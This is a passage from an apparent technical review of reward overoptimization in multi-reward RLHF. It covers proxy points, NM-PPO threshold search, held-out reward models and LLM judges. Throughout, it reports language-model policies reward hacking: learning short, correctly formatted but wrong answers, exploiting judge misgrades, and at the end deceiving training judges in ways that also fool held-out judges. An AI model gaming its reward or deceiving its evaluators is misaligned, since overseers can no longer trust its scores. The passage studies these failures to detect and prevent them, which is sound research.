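Even when the rewards are correlated, the ambiguity remains if both runs follow straight lines. For example, if y rises half as fast as x in one run and x rises half as fast as y in the other, the expression (y − x/2)(x − y/2) is zero at every measurement. Adding any multiple of it to the surface moves the peak without changing the fit. Real runs curve, and runs with different seeds take different paths, so the DailyDialog data contain some information about the interaction, but how much is unknown. The density mask keeps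 the chosen point near the data but adds no information about the interaction.

A remedy is to include runs that train on both rewards at once. In the invented example, one run on the equally weighted sum would be enough, because the three candidate surfaces give different gold scores along the line y = x. Moskovitz and colleagues did ten such runs, with weights between 0.25 and 1 on each reward, but used them to choose the fixed weights for an ordinary PPO baseline. Measurements from these runs could have filled in the middle of the surface without extra training.

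Moskovitz and colleagues also refitted the surface with 10 and with 5 measurements per run instead of 20. It kept its overall shape, and the highest point stayed in the region where both scores are high. This is only somewhat encouraging, because five measurements in each of ten runs make 50 data points, fewer than the 66 coefficients. Infinitely many polynomials of degree 10 then pass through all the points, and the fitting software determines which one is chosen. All three fits also used the same ten runs, so the comparison doesn't show how the surface would change with new seeds.

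A joint surface can also have several peaks. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the quality curve for a single reward can have at most one interior peak or trough, but this limit does not extend to two scores that can vary independently. The DailyDialog surface has at least one local maximum below its highest peak, which may be real or an artifact of the high-degree polynomial.

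The best evidence for the joint proxy points comes from the second phase, where runs that held both scores at these points ended with a higher evaluation score than runs that held them at the two single-reward peaks. This comparison doesn't show that the joint proxy points were the best pair available.

Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between reward models significantly influences the proxy points, but their result does not show that correlation was responsible. They report no correlation coefficient and studied only one pair of rewards. An interaction in the evaluation score would produce the same result even if the two rewards were uncorrelated. Separating the two effects would require varying the correlation without changing how the evaluation score is computed, for instance by training several versions of one reward model that overlap with the other to different degrees.

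### A gold score designed to peak

Moskovitz and colleagues write that they wanted an evaluation metric for which Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, and that they were not trying to model human preferences. The rise and fall of the evaluation score therefore results partly from how they built the metric. The experiment demonstrates a way to locate peaks once they exist, but it provides no evidence that METEOR stops tracking human judgement at 0.23 or that intent classifiers do at 0.48.

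The sample replies in the paper show that the scores are only loosely connected to human judgement. In one conversation, a patient with a sore throat and a headache is about to be examined. A reply that asks about the patient's condition and whether there is a fever scored 0.70. Another that asks for the patient's name and then adds "Moth" twice still scored 0.60. In a conversation about being rejected by New York University, one of the two highest-scoring replies begins "If it wasn't a big enough place to be a professor".

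The evaluation score also overlaps with the METEOR reward, because METEOR, BLEU and ROUGE-2 all measure similarity to the same reference reply. Training on METEOR is therefore likely to raise half of the evaluation score directly. A component judged by people, or by an unrelated reward model, would not have this advantage and could peak earlier.

Component scores do not fully determine the gold score. Two policies can have the same average METEOR and intent scores but differ in diversity, and the fitted surface then predicts a gold score between theirs. The sweeps also ran without a KL penalty, whereas the constrained runs in the second phase are trained to stay close to the initial policy. These runs can therefore reach the same pair of component scores with a different gold score than the surface predicts.

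### Three or more components

Each additional component makes the surface harder to fit. The table assumes five runs per reward and 20 measurements per run, as in the DailyDialog experiment.

| Components | Measurements | Coefficients, degree 10 | Coefficients, degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 66 | 6 |
| 3 | 300 | 286 | 10 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,001 | 15 |
| 5 | 500 | 3,003 | 21 |

With three components there is barely one measurement per coefficient, and with four there are fewer measurements than coefficients. A quadratic surface still has few enough coefficients to fit, but it allows only one peak and assumes that quality falls equally fast on both sides of it. Estimating its interaction terms also requires runs that train on several rewards together. With five components there are ten pairs, so one mixed run per pair would add ten runs to the 25 single-reward runs.

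Measurements that cover the range of two reward models reasonably well will also be sparse when a third is added, and a mask strict enough to exclude guesswork may hide most of the surface. In their one experiment with three components, which added BLEU to METEOR and intent, Moskovitz and colleagues searched for thresholds during training instead of fitting a surface. BLEU was also one of the six metrics in the evaluation score, which makes it an unusually safe reward to optimise.

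No published study appears to have repeated the joint fit with three or more learned reward models. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that earlier work had not examined how multi-objective reward models, which score attributes such as correctness and verbosity separately, relate to reward hacking.

The closest follow-ups each address only part of the problem. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) combines several hand-written features, such as length, repetition and relevance to the query, and compares the combined score with a gold reward model throughout training. The goal is a combined score that rises whenever the gold score rises. Such a score would have no proxy point, so the study does not look for a separate limit on each feature.

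*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a reward model based on a language model and a separate gold model, which is closer to current practice than METEOR. But it uses only one reward, so there is no surface to fit. The paper repeated the sweep several times and kept the most conservative proxy point. This precaution is hard to apply to several rewards. On the invented surface, the best value of y is 1 − x/2, so a developer who cautiously lowers the x threshold from 0.67 to 0.5 should raise the y threshold to 0.75. Lowering both thresholds would leave y further from its best value.

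### When sound rewards fail together

Two studies from 2026 describe a more serious limitation of single-reward sweeps. In both, every component measures something worthwhile, but combining them causes damage.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2, because the policy had learned to give short, correctly formatted, wrong answers.

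Training with equal weights lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three benchmarks from 56% to 38%, but raised that of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base from 8% to 16%. Yuan and colleagues propose adjusting the weights during training so that components that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving count for more. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 61% accuracy, but its average over all three criteria was 67, compared with 75 under equal weights.

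Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain this kind of failure with a simple model. Suppose a policy can either work a problem out or guess. Working it out gives a correct answer 91% of the time and a short one 10% of the time. Guessing always gives a short answer, which is correct 10% of the time. With one point for correctness and one for brevity, working the problem out earns 1.01 points on average and guessing earns 1.10, so training on the sum ends with the policy guessing. They prove that this happens under an idealised version of GRPO, whatever the policy's initial behaviour. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

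In their simulation of this case, half of the policy's initial responses were useless because they neither worked the problem out nor guessed. True quality, which they defined as 90% correctness and 10% brevity, first rose as useless responses disappeared and then fell as guessing took over. The gold score therefore peaks even though neither reward ever misjudges a response. A sweep on correctness alone would find no limit, because the policy would learn to work problems out. The peak depends on which rewards are trained together, so adding a component to a composite can create a proxy point that no earlier sweep contained.

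Their remedy also starts by training briefly on each reward alone, but it measures how far the policy moves and needs no gold score. The reward that moves the policy least becomes the anchor, and the other reward counts only for responses that satisfy the anchor. Qwen3-4B trained this way with a brevity reward solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when trained on the plain sum of the rewards. The anchor in these experiments was correctness, which is binary. For a graded score such as helpfulness, a developer would first have to choose the minimum score that satisfies the anchor.

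## Can the thresholds be found within a single training run?

The joint fit takes ten training runs before constrained training can begin, and each added component requires more runs. Moskovitz and colleagues tried looking for the thresholds while training a single policy instead. In their DailyDialog setting, this gave good results with less than a fifth of the training steps, but they tested it on very few problems, and that setting made the search easy.

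### Searching without a gradient

Training adjusts a policy's parameters by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the reward. No such gradient is readily available for the thresholds, because a threshold affects the gold score only indirectly. It changes the Lagrange multipliers, which change how PPO weights the rewards, and the policy then shifts over many updates. A developer can score the resulting policy, but that score doesn't show what a slightly higher threshold would have produced. Finding out by trial would take an extra stretch of training for every component each time the thresholds are adjusted.

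Gradient-free search needs only the scores. To set N quantities, the Nelder-Mead algorithm (1965) keeps N + 1 candidates, which form the corners of a shape called a simplex. With two component rewards, the candidates are three pairs of thresholds, and the simplex is a triangle. In each round the algorithm tries to replace the worst corner with a better one, so the triangle gradually moves towards higher scores. Moskovitz and colleagues chose this local method because each new set of thresholds lies near the previous ones, so the policy needs few updates to reach it.

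They call the combination NM-PPO. It works as follows:

1. Train the policy with ξ-PPO to each of the N + 1 starting sets in turn, and record the gold score at each.
2. Rank the sets by gold score, and average the thresholds of all sets except the worst. This average is the centroid.
3. **Reflection:** go from the worst set through the centroid and the same distance beyond it. Train to the new set and score it. If it beats the second-worst set but not the best, it replaces the worst.
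4. **Expansion:** if the reflected set beats the best one, go twice as far from the centroid in the same direction, then train and score again.
5. **Contraction:** if the reflected set does not beat the second-worst, drop it and try the point halfway between the worst set and the centroid.
6. **Shrinkage:** if the contracted set does not beat the worst either, move every set halfway towards the best one and score the moved sets.

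Steps 2 to 6 then repeat.

### One round in numbers

Suppose the three starting sets, written as (intent, METEOR), have these invented scores:

| Set | Thresholds | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.44, 0.16) | 0.60 |
| B | (0.46, 0.18) | 0.63 |
| C | (0.42, 0.19) | 0.56 |

C is the worst. The centroid of A and B is (0.45, 0.17), and C reflects through it to (0.48, 0.15). What happens next depends on the gold score there:

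| Score at (0.48, 0.15) | Next move | New sets scored this round |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.63 | Try (0.51, 0.13) | 2 |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.63 | Replace C with (0.48, 0.15) | 1 |
| 0.60 or less | Try (0.435, 0.18); replace C if it scores above 0.56 | 2 |
| 0.60 or less, and the contraction also fails | Move A to (0.45, 0.17) and C to (0.44, 0.185) | 4 |

The expanded set has a METEOR threshold of 0.13, lower than in any of the starting sets. Because ξ-PPO holds scores at their thresholds from both sides, it would push METEOR down to 0.13. The scores are only weak evidence for lowering METEOR, since a plane through the three points rises by 0.017 for every 0.01 increase in intent but by only 0.002 for every 0.01 decrease in METEOR. The threshold drops mainly because the worst set happened to have the highest METEOR threshold. The surface fitted to the real data peaks at a METEOR score of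 0.23, so on that surface the search would have to raise the threshold again. Later rounds can do this, but each correction requires more training.

### An error in the printed algorithm

The paper's pseudocode does not work as printed. Its inequalities are written to minimize, as is standard for Nelder-Mead, but NM-PPO has to maximize the gold score.

Suppose the reflected set in the example scores 0.66, better than all three starting sets. The first printed test accepts a reflected set that scores at least as high as the best set (0.63) and below the second-worst (0.60), which is impossible. The second test expands only if the reflected score is lower than the best, and 0.66 is not. The algorithm therefore discards the improvement and contracts, keeping the contracted set only if it scores below 0.56. A reflected score of 0.50 would have led to expansion. Ranking the sets from lowest to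 highest makes the tests consistent, but the search then moves toward the worst thresholds.

A developer can either reverse the inequalities or keep them and have the search minimize the negative of the gold score. The reported searches moved toward higher values on the fitted surface, so the mistake is probably in the write-up and not in the code that produced the results.

There are three smaller problems:

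- The test for expansion refers to a set numbered 0, although the numbering starts at 1.
- After shrinkage, the loop returns to the ranking step without scoring the sets it has just moved.
- The algorithm compares the expanded set with the old best set, not with the reflected one. If the reflected set scores 0.66 and the expanded set 0.64, it keeps the expanded set. Many implementations of Nelder-Mead keep the better of the two.

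### Details that made it work

Moskovitz and colleagues found the choice of starting sets of thresholds crucial. They generated these sets by randomly perturbing the initial policy's METEOR and intent scores. When thresholds could come from anywhere in the range, the search produced pairs that no policy could reach in practice, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.

They also limited the training for any one set of thresholds to an eighth of the whole run. Without this cap, the policy often spent most of the run training toward thresholds it could not reach. When training reaches the cap, the search scores the policy even if it has not reached the intended thresholds, but the printed algorithm still records the score under those thresholds. If the intended thresholds are (0.51, 0.13) and the policy reaches (0.49, 0.14) instead, the simplex stores the score for (0.49,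 0.14) as the score for (0.51, 0.13).

Finally, if both thresholds in a new set are within 5% of those in a set that the policy has already reached, the search skips the training and reuses the earlier score. This saves steps but makes the search coarse. In the worked example, shrinkage moves C to (0.44, 0.185), which is within 5% of both B, which scored 0.63, and the contracted set (0.435, 0.18), which the search has just rejected for scoring 0.56 or less. The description of the method does not specify which score to use.

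Moskovitz and colleagues used coefficients of 1, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 for reflection, expansion, contraction and shrinkage. They did not tune these values and think others might work better.

### What it costs

NM-PPO ran for 256,000 training steps, twice the usual length, and took about 20 hours on one A100 GPU.

| | Joint fit, then ξ-PPO | NM-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find thresholds | 10 × 128,000 steps | None |
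| Final run | 128,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
| Total | 1,408,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
| GPU time | 88 to 110 hours | About 20 hours |

NM-PPO therefore used 18% as many steps. An ordinary PPO run with fixed weights takes no fewer steps than the joint fit, because Moskovitz and colleagues also used ten runs to choose its weights. The total for NM-PPO excludes any trial runs they used to learn how to choose the starting sets and the cap.

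The cap limits each set to one eighth of the 256,000 steps, which is 32,000 steps, or 25 PPO updates of 1,280 steps each. If every set uses its full allowance, the run scores only eight sets. Three of these form the starting triangle. The other five allow at most five successful reflections, or two expansions and one reflection, and a single failed round that ends in shrinkage can use four of them. The run has time for more sets if the policy reaches some of them early. With seven components and the same cap, the starting simplex would use all eight sets, leaving none for the search.

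Scoring so few sets helps when people supply the gold scores. A developer running NM-PPO might need ratings for only about a dozen policies, whereas the joint fit used 200 measurements.

In the three-component experiment with BLEU, run with three seeds, NM-PPO ended with a higher evaluation score than PPO and used about a third as many steps, counting the 15 runs used to tune PPO's weights. PPO's weights were fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how close the search came to the best thresholds.

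### How far to trust the result

Nelder-Mead is a local search method, so it can miss the global maximum. Moskovitz and colleagues plotted two search paths over the fitted surface; one ended at a local maximum and the other at the global one. The usual remedy is to restart from different sets of thresholds, but five NM-PPO runs take 1,280,000 steps in total, as many as the ten runs for the joint fit.

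The search also treats every score as exact. If B is really better than A by 0.03 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the search will rank them the wrong way round about 14% of the time. Reusing scores makes this worse, because one measurement that is too high by chance can then be applied to all the nearby sets. Picking the highest score also adds a bias. If eight sets were equally good, the highest of their measured scores would on average be 0.028 too high. Human ratings are noisier than the automatic metrics used here.

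The policy does not restart for each set of thresholds, so a set's score also depends on the training that came before it. When the search selects a late set, the cause may be the thresholds, the extra training or the path the policy took. Training a fresh policy with the chosen thresholds would help to separate these. It would add 128,000 steps, for a total of 384,000, which is still well under a third of the steps the joint fit takes.

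The search can also miss good regions that the policy passes through, because it measures the gold score only when the policy reaches a set of thresholds or the cap expires. Moskovitz and colleagues measured the score more often for their plots, and in one run they saw the policy pass through a high-scoring region on its way to the next set. The best set is not always the last, so a developer has to save the policy at every set.

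Probably the most serious caveat, which the paper itself raises, is that policies could reach only a small range of threshold pairs, so there was a moderate chance that one of the three starting pairs was already reasonable. In that case, much of the good result would come from ξ-PPO and sensible starting values, and little from the search. Comparing the final score with the best score in the starting simplex would show how much the search added, but the paper does not report this comparison.

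### Other ways to set the thresholds

Several other methods adjust thresholds, weights or reward models automatically. None of the tests described below used a gold score to find the proxy points of several reward models.

| Method | How it would set a threshold | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | Predicts the gold score of untried sets | Apparently none for thresholds |
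| Resilient constrained learning | Relaxes thresholds that are costly to meet | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Meta-gradients | Estimates how the threshold affects the next updates | Reward weights only |
| Offline dual methods | Predicts the effect of many thresholds from stored responses | One safety constraint |

#### Bayesian optimisation

Moskovitz and colleagues suggested Bayesian optimisation as an alternative to Nelder-Mead but did not try it. The method fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model predicts the score for any untried set of thresholds and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A common rule is to try next the set with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

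Suppose the best score is 0.63. One candidate has a predicted score of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the predictions are normally distributed, the expected improvements are 0.011 and 0.015, so the method tries the second candidate, which has a lower predicted score but a greater chance of scoring well above 0.63.

The statistical model would address two weaknesses of NM-PPO, because it can allow for noise in the scores and it uses every measurement instead of only those in the current simplex. It also makes it easy to record each score against the component scores that the policy actually reached. However, the method may jump between distant sets, and within a single run the policy would have to train from one to the next. Moskovitz and colleagues chose a local search to avoid this extra training. The statistical model would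 also normally assume that a set has the same expected score whenever the policy reaches it, but path dependence means that the expected score can differ.

#### Resilient constrained learning

Resilient constrained learning allows training to miss a threshold, at a price. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) sets out the general form, which it credits to Hounie and colleagues (2023). Applied to a component score v with threshold θ, the constraint becomes

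v ≥ θ − u

where u is the relaxation, which cannot be negative, and training pays a cost of (k/2)u² for it. One more unit of relaxation saves λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and costs ku. The two balance at u = λ/k, so the constraints that are hardest to meet relax the most. If a safety threshold is 0.8, its multiplier settles at 0.5 and k is 10, the threshold relaxes by 0.05 to 0.75. As k grows without limit, the original threshold returns.

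*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) explains why this is useful. Fixed limits may be too strict for any model to satisfy together, and the effect of loosening one depends on the model, the data and the training algorithm in ways that are hard to know in advance. *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (2024) applied the technique to diffusion models, which generate data such as images by removing noise step by step, and adjusted the thresholds during training to avoid an exhaustive search for good values.

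*Every Sample Counts* (2026) tests the method on language models in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers rather than from a reward. The constraints apply to individual examples, and each can relax by a different amount. In the experiments, changing the penalty for relaxing them efficiently controlled the trade-off between the main objective and meeting the constraints.

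The method could help NM-PPO when the policy cannot meet a proposed set of thresholds, because the thresholds would relax and the policy would not have to train until the cap expired. It cannot find proxy points on its own, because it does not use the gold score. It relaxes thresholds that are hard to meet, which are not necessarily the ones set past their proxy points. A policy that has found an easy way to exploit a reward model meets a high threshold easily, so the multiplier stays small and the threshold hardly relaxes, even though it should be lowered. This form of the method also never raises a threshold that is too low.

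#### Meta-gradients

A meta-gradient is an estimate of how a training setting affects the result of the next few updates. It offers a short-range version of the gradient that the thresholds seem to lack. Let a be the direction in the policy's parameters that raises the component score fastest, and b the direction that raises the gold score fastest. Raising the threshold by a small amount δ raises the multiplier in proportion to δ, and the next policy update moves a little further along a. The gold score therefore changes by

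(a positive constant) × δ × (a · b)

where a · b is positive if the two directions broadly agree and negative if they conflict. The rule is to raise the threshold while a · b is positive and lower it when it turns negative. Along the path that training follows, this change of sign marks the point where pushing the component higher stops helping.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO can estimate b from the gold scores of sampled responses, without differentiating the gold model. But they need those scores at every update, which rules out human raters. If running a gold model that often is practical, the developer could simply train on it. Using the gold score in every update also means the policy indirectly optimises it, so the score is no longer an independent check. NM-PPO has this problem too, but its search uses far fewer gold scores.

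The closest test on language models adjusts weights rather than thresholds. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) used a gradient-based rule to update the weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity during training with GRPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm. This gave better trade-offs between the objectives than the fixed weights in the comparison. The weight on accuracy rose throughout training, which the paper attributes to accuracy being harder to learn. Raising the weight is reasonable when a higher accuracy score means more correct answers. But if a learned reward model has a proxy point, continually raising its weight could push the policy past that point.

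*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the reward model during training. An outer level fits the reward model to human preferences while an inner level trains a language model to write tweets with positive sentiment. This method did substantially better than standard RLHF, which keeps the reward model frozen. However, the task is small and has only one reward. Updating the reward model also moves any proxy point instead of locating it.

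#### Evaluating many thresholds offline

Offline dual methods predict a threshold's effect before any policy is trained. They work because the best policy under a KL penalty is a reweighted version of the initial one. With a main reward r, a constrained score g with multiplier λ, and a KL penalty of weight β, each response's weight is proportional to exp((r + λg)/β). A developer can therefore estimate average scores under the best policy by taking weighted averages over stored responses from the initial policy, and can reuse those responses for every value of λ.

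Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them for helpfulness and safety. They then chose eight safety margins, from −1.4 to 5.4 points relative to the initial model, and calculated the multiplier for each by minimising a convex function, which is easy because the function has only one variable per constraint. They trained a model with each multiplier, and each model's measured safety was close to the prediction.

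The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The multipliers stabilized with about 600 prompts, but they were too large with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins.

Huang and colleagues took the margins as given and did not look for a peak in quality. A developer could do so by giving each stored response a gold score as well. In an invented case with a single prompt, three responses are equally likely at first. Their component scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their gold scores are 0, 1 and 0.5. With no main reward and β = 1, as when a policy stays as close as possible to the initial one, the weights are proportional to exp(λ × component score):

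| Multiplier λ | Average component score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 0.51 |

The gold score peaks at a component score of 1.58, which is the predicted proxy point. When there are several components, each has its own multiplier, and the developer can reuse the same stored responses for every combination of multipliers. Each prediction starts from the initial policy, so the order in which the developer tries the thresholds doesn't matter.

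Reweighting has limited coverage because it can only choose among responses that the initial policy produced. Choosing the best of 128 corresponds to a KL divergence of 3.9 nats, while PPO can move much further from the initial policy and produce responses that never appeared in the sample. Scoring 128,000 responses also requires a gold model or an automatic metric. Huang and colleagues tested only one constraint, and they trained with a preference-based method instead of PPO. An offline search might still supply better starting sets for NM-PPO than random changes to the initial policy's scores.

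## What can replace human ratings as the yardstick?

Human ratings can serve as the gold score for locating a proxy point, but neighbouring checkpoints differ so little in quality that telling them apart takes thousands of ratings. Developers therefore use held-out judges, which are reward models, language models or metrics that score the outputs but play no part in the training reward. Outside the gold-model sweeps, these judges also make errors, and they can badly mislead a developer if those errors grow while the policy is exploiting the training reward.

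### How many labels a peak takes

Suppose people compare each checkpoint's responses with a fixed set of reference responses, and the gold score is the share of comparisons that the checkpoint wins. Near a 50% win rate, a single comparison has a variance of 0.25. With n independent comparisons per checkpoint, the difference between two win rates has a variance of 0.5/n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, a developer needs

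n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / δ²

comparisons per checkpoint, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A 5-point difference takes about 1,570 comparisons per checkpoint, and a 2-point difference about 9,800.

Differences near a peak are smaller still, because the loss in quality grows with the square of the distance from the top. In an invented example, the proxy point is 2.0 and the win rate is 2 points lower at proxy scores of 1.6 and 2.4:

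| Distance from the proxy point | Win rate lost | Comparisons per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 points | about 610 |
| 0.4 | 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 points | about 157,000 |

Halving the distance multiplies the number of labels needed by 16. Fitting one curve to the whole run pools the labels from all checkpoints, so each checkpoint needs fewer, but the total is still large. The joint fit on DailyDialog used 200 measurements, which would require 314,000 comparisons at 1,570 each.

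Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts somewhat reduces the number of labels needed. Some prompts are easy to win because the reference response is poor. This helps both checkpoints, so it partly cancels out when we take the difference between them. If the two checkpoints' results on the same prompt have a correlation of r, the required number of labels is multiplied by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 reduces 1,570 to about 785.

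Comparing two checkpoints directly saves more. If one wins 52.5% of its comparisons with the reference and the other wins 47.5%, the formula used to train reward models predicts that the better one wins about 55% of direct comparisons. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 785 comparisons, a quarter of the 3,140 needed for two separate win rates. But each direct comparison covers only two checkpoints, and a sweep with 20 checkpoints has 190 pairs.

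An automatic judge can make 10,000 comparisons at every checkpoint, which nearly eliminates random error but does not reduce any systematic error.

### What a held-out judge has to get right

A judge's average score at a checkpoint equals the true quality plus the judge's average error there. If the error is the same at every checkpoint, it shifts the judge's curve up or down without moving the peak. If the error rises during training, the curve peaks too late.

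Suppose true quality is x − x²/2, where x is the proxy score. It peaks at x = 1 with a value of 0.5. If a judge overestimates quality by 0.2x, its scores peak at x = 1.2, where true quality is still 0.48. If it overestimates quality by x, its scores peak at x = 2, where true quality has fallen back to 0. Because true quality is nearly flat around its peak, a held-out judge can share a little of the training reward's error without losing much quality, but it can't share most of it.

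*Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies this reasoning to rubric-based training. In this setup, a language model judges each response against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as satisfied. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger model from a different family both grade responses to a separate set of prompts. The paper treats divergence between their score curves as the sign of reward hacking, because a fixed bias in either judge shifts its curve by a constant and can't create or hide a divergence.

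This holds only if the bias is the same for every response. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for every 100 words. Its rule never changes, but if the average answer grows from 200 to 500 words during training, the judge's average error grows by 0.3 points. Most known biases of language-model judges similarly favour some feature of the text, and optimisation changes how common such features are.

### Other reward models

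The simplest check is to score responses to new prompts with the training reward model itself. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare each checkpoint's responses with the previous policy's on a fixed validation set. They keep the checkpoint that wins most often, as judged by the reward model that ranked the training responses. This check can reveal overfitting to the training prompts but not overoptimization, which raises the proxy score on new prompts too. Their final policy did improve according to an outside judge, GPT-4, so the method can produce a better model even though it can't locate the peak in true quality.

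A reward model trained on a separate half of the preference data is a better check. The developer splits the comparisons at random, fits one reward model to each half, trains the policy on one and tracks the other. Each score then has three parts:

score = true quality + shared error + own error

Each model's own error comes from the particular comparisons in its half of the data. Training raises the first model's own error but doesn't tend to raise the second's, so the second score falls behind. The shared error comes from what the two models have in common, such as raters, kinds of prompt and base model. If the raters liked long answers, both models learned to give them higher scores, so both scores rise as the answers get longer.

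A gap between the two scores is therefore good evidence that the policy has started exploiting errors, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence that it hasn't. The held-out score will tend to peak too late, or not at all if most of the error is shared. If the achievable gain is proportional to √log M, as in the theory of Aouad and colleagues, splitting 300,000 comparisons in half lowers it by only about 3%.

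To reduce the shared error, a developer has to change its sources. A general reward model, fitted to preference data from many other projects, learns from different raters and prompts. A reward model built on another family of language models has different pretraining. Both are likely to be less accurate on the developer's own task than a model trained on the second half of the developer's data, so they remove some shared error but add other error. If this other error stays constant during training, it does not move the peak. Neither change would remove shared error that comes from preferences common to raters everywhere.

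### Language models as judges

Language-model judges need no preference data, and a developer can use judges from several model families at once. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to track Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct policies trained on medical and science questions. The policies trained on rubric scores from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference in score came from the judges.

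Under the weak judge, the training score rose until the end of the run or nearly so, while the panel's score peaked around the middle and then levelled off or declined. HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, confirmed this pattern for the medical run. The weak-judge policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

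To measure exploitation more directly, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied since the checkpoint 25 steps earlier and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

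The panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. This is reassuring for ordinary responses but less so for optimised ones, because training pushes the policy towards responses that judges misgrade. An agreement rate also combines two kinds of error, only one of which benefits the policy. When a judge wrongly marks a criterion as satisfied, the policy can learn to repeat whatever caused the mistake. In science, GPT-4o-mini made this error on 19.8% of criteria and the opposite error on only 4.4%.

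#### Errors that judges share

The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the panel unanimously rejected a new credit. In 36% of them, the judge had accepted part of a multi-part criterion. In 35% it had credited something the response never stated, and in 29% it had accepted a related claim or merely the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the two judges' proportions were nearly identical in both subjects and throughout training.

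If the panel members also make these mistakes, they will sometimes accept what the training judge wrongly accepted. Exploitation is counted only when all three members reject a credit, so the measured amount is a lower bound, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out errors common to the panel and the training judges. Wang and colleagues describe the same danger in their survey of reward hacking. When judges and policies adapt to each other over successive rounds, they often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

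Replacing the judge also leaves the grading criteria unchanged. When the three models on the panel used the rubric, they rated the medical policy trained with the stronger judge above the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models rated the original model higher on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy had learned to include more.

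A developer who tracked only the panel's rubric score would have seen steady improvement and no proxy point. This suggests that a held-out evaluation should differ from the training reward as much in its question as in its judge. However, the judgement without a rubric also comes from a model, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it against human preferences.

#### A signal without a judge

Grading every criterion with three large models at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then measured how much less likely the policy was to produce these responses when the rubric was removed from the prompt. A small difference means the policy already writes as though the rubric were in its prompt.

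Within each run, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. That is close enough to show that a run has gone too far, but coarse for setting a threshold. In the weak-judge medical run, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and the training score could change substantially in 100 steps. Each configuration ran only once, so it is unclear how much the distance between the two peaks varies between runs. The method also requires written criteria, so it does not directly apply to a reward model that returns a single number.

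### Policies that please judges they never met

A more serious failure occurs when a policy learns to deceive the training judge in a way that also deceives the held-out one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in an updated version of the gold-model sweep. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. Its scores were used to train smaller Qwen3 judges, which then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

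Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. For policies trained with the immediate judges, the gold score followed the familiar curve, rising and then falling, while most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge. Neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the decline, though the larger judge delayed it and raised the peak.

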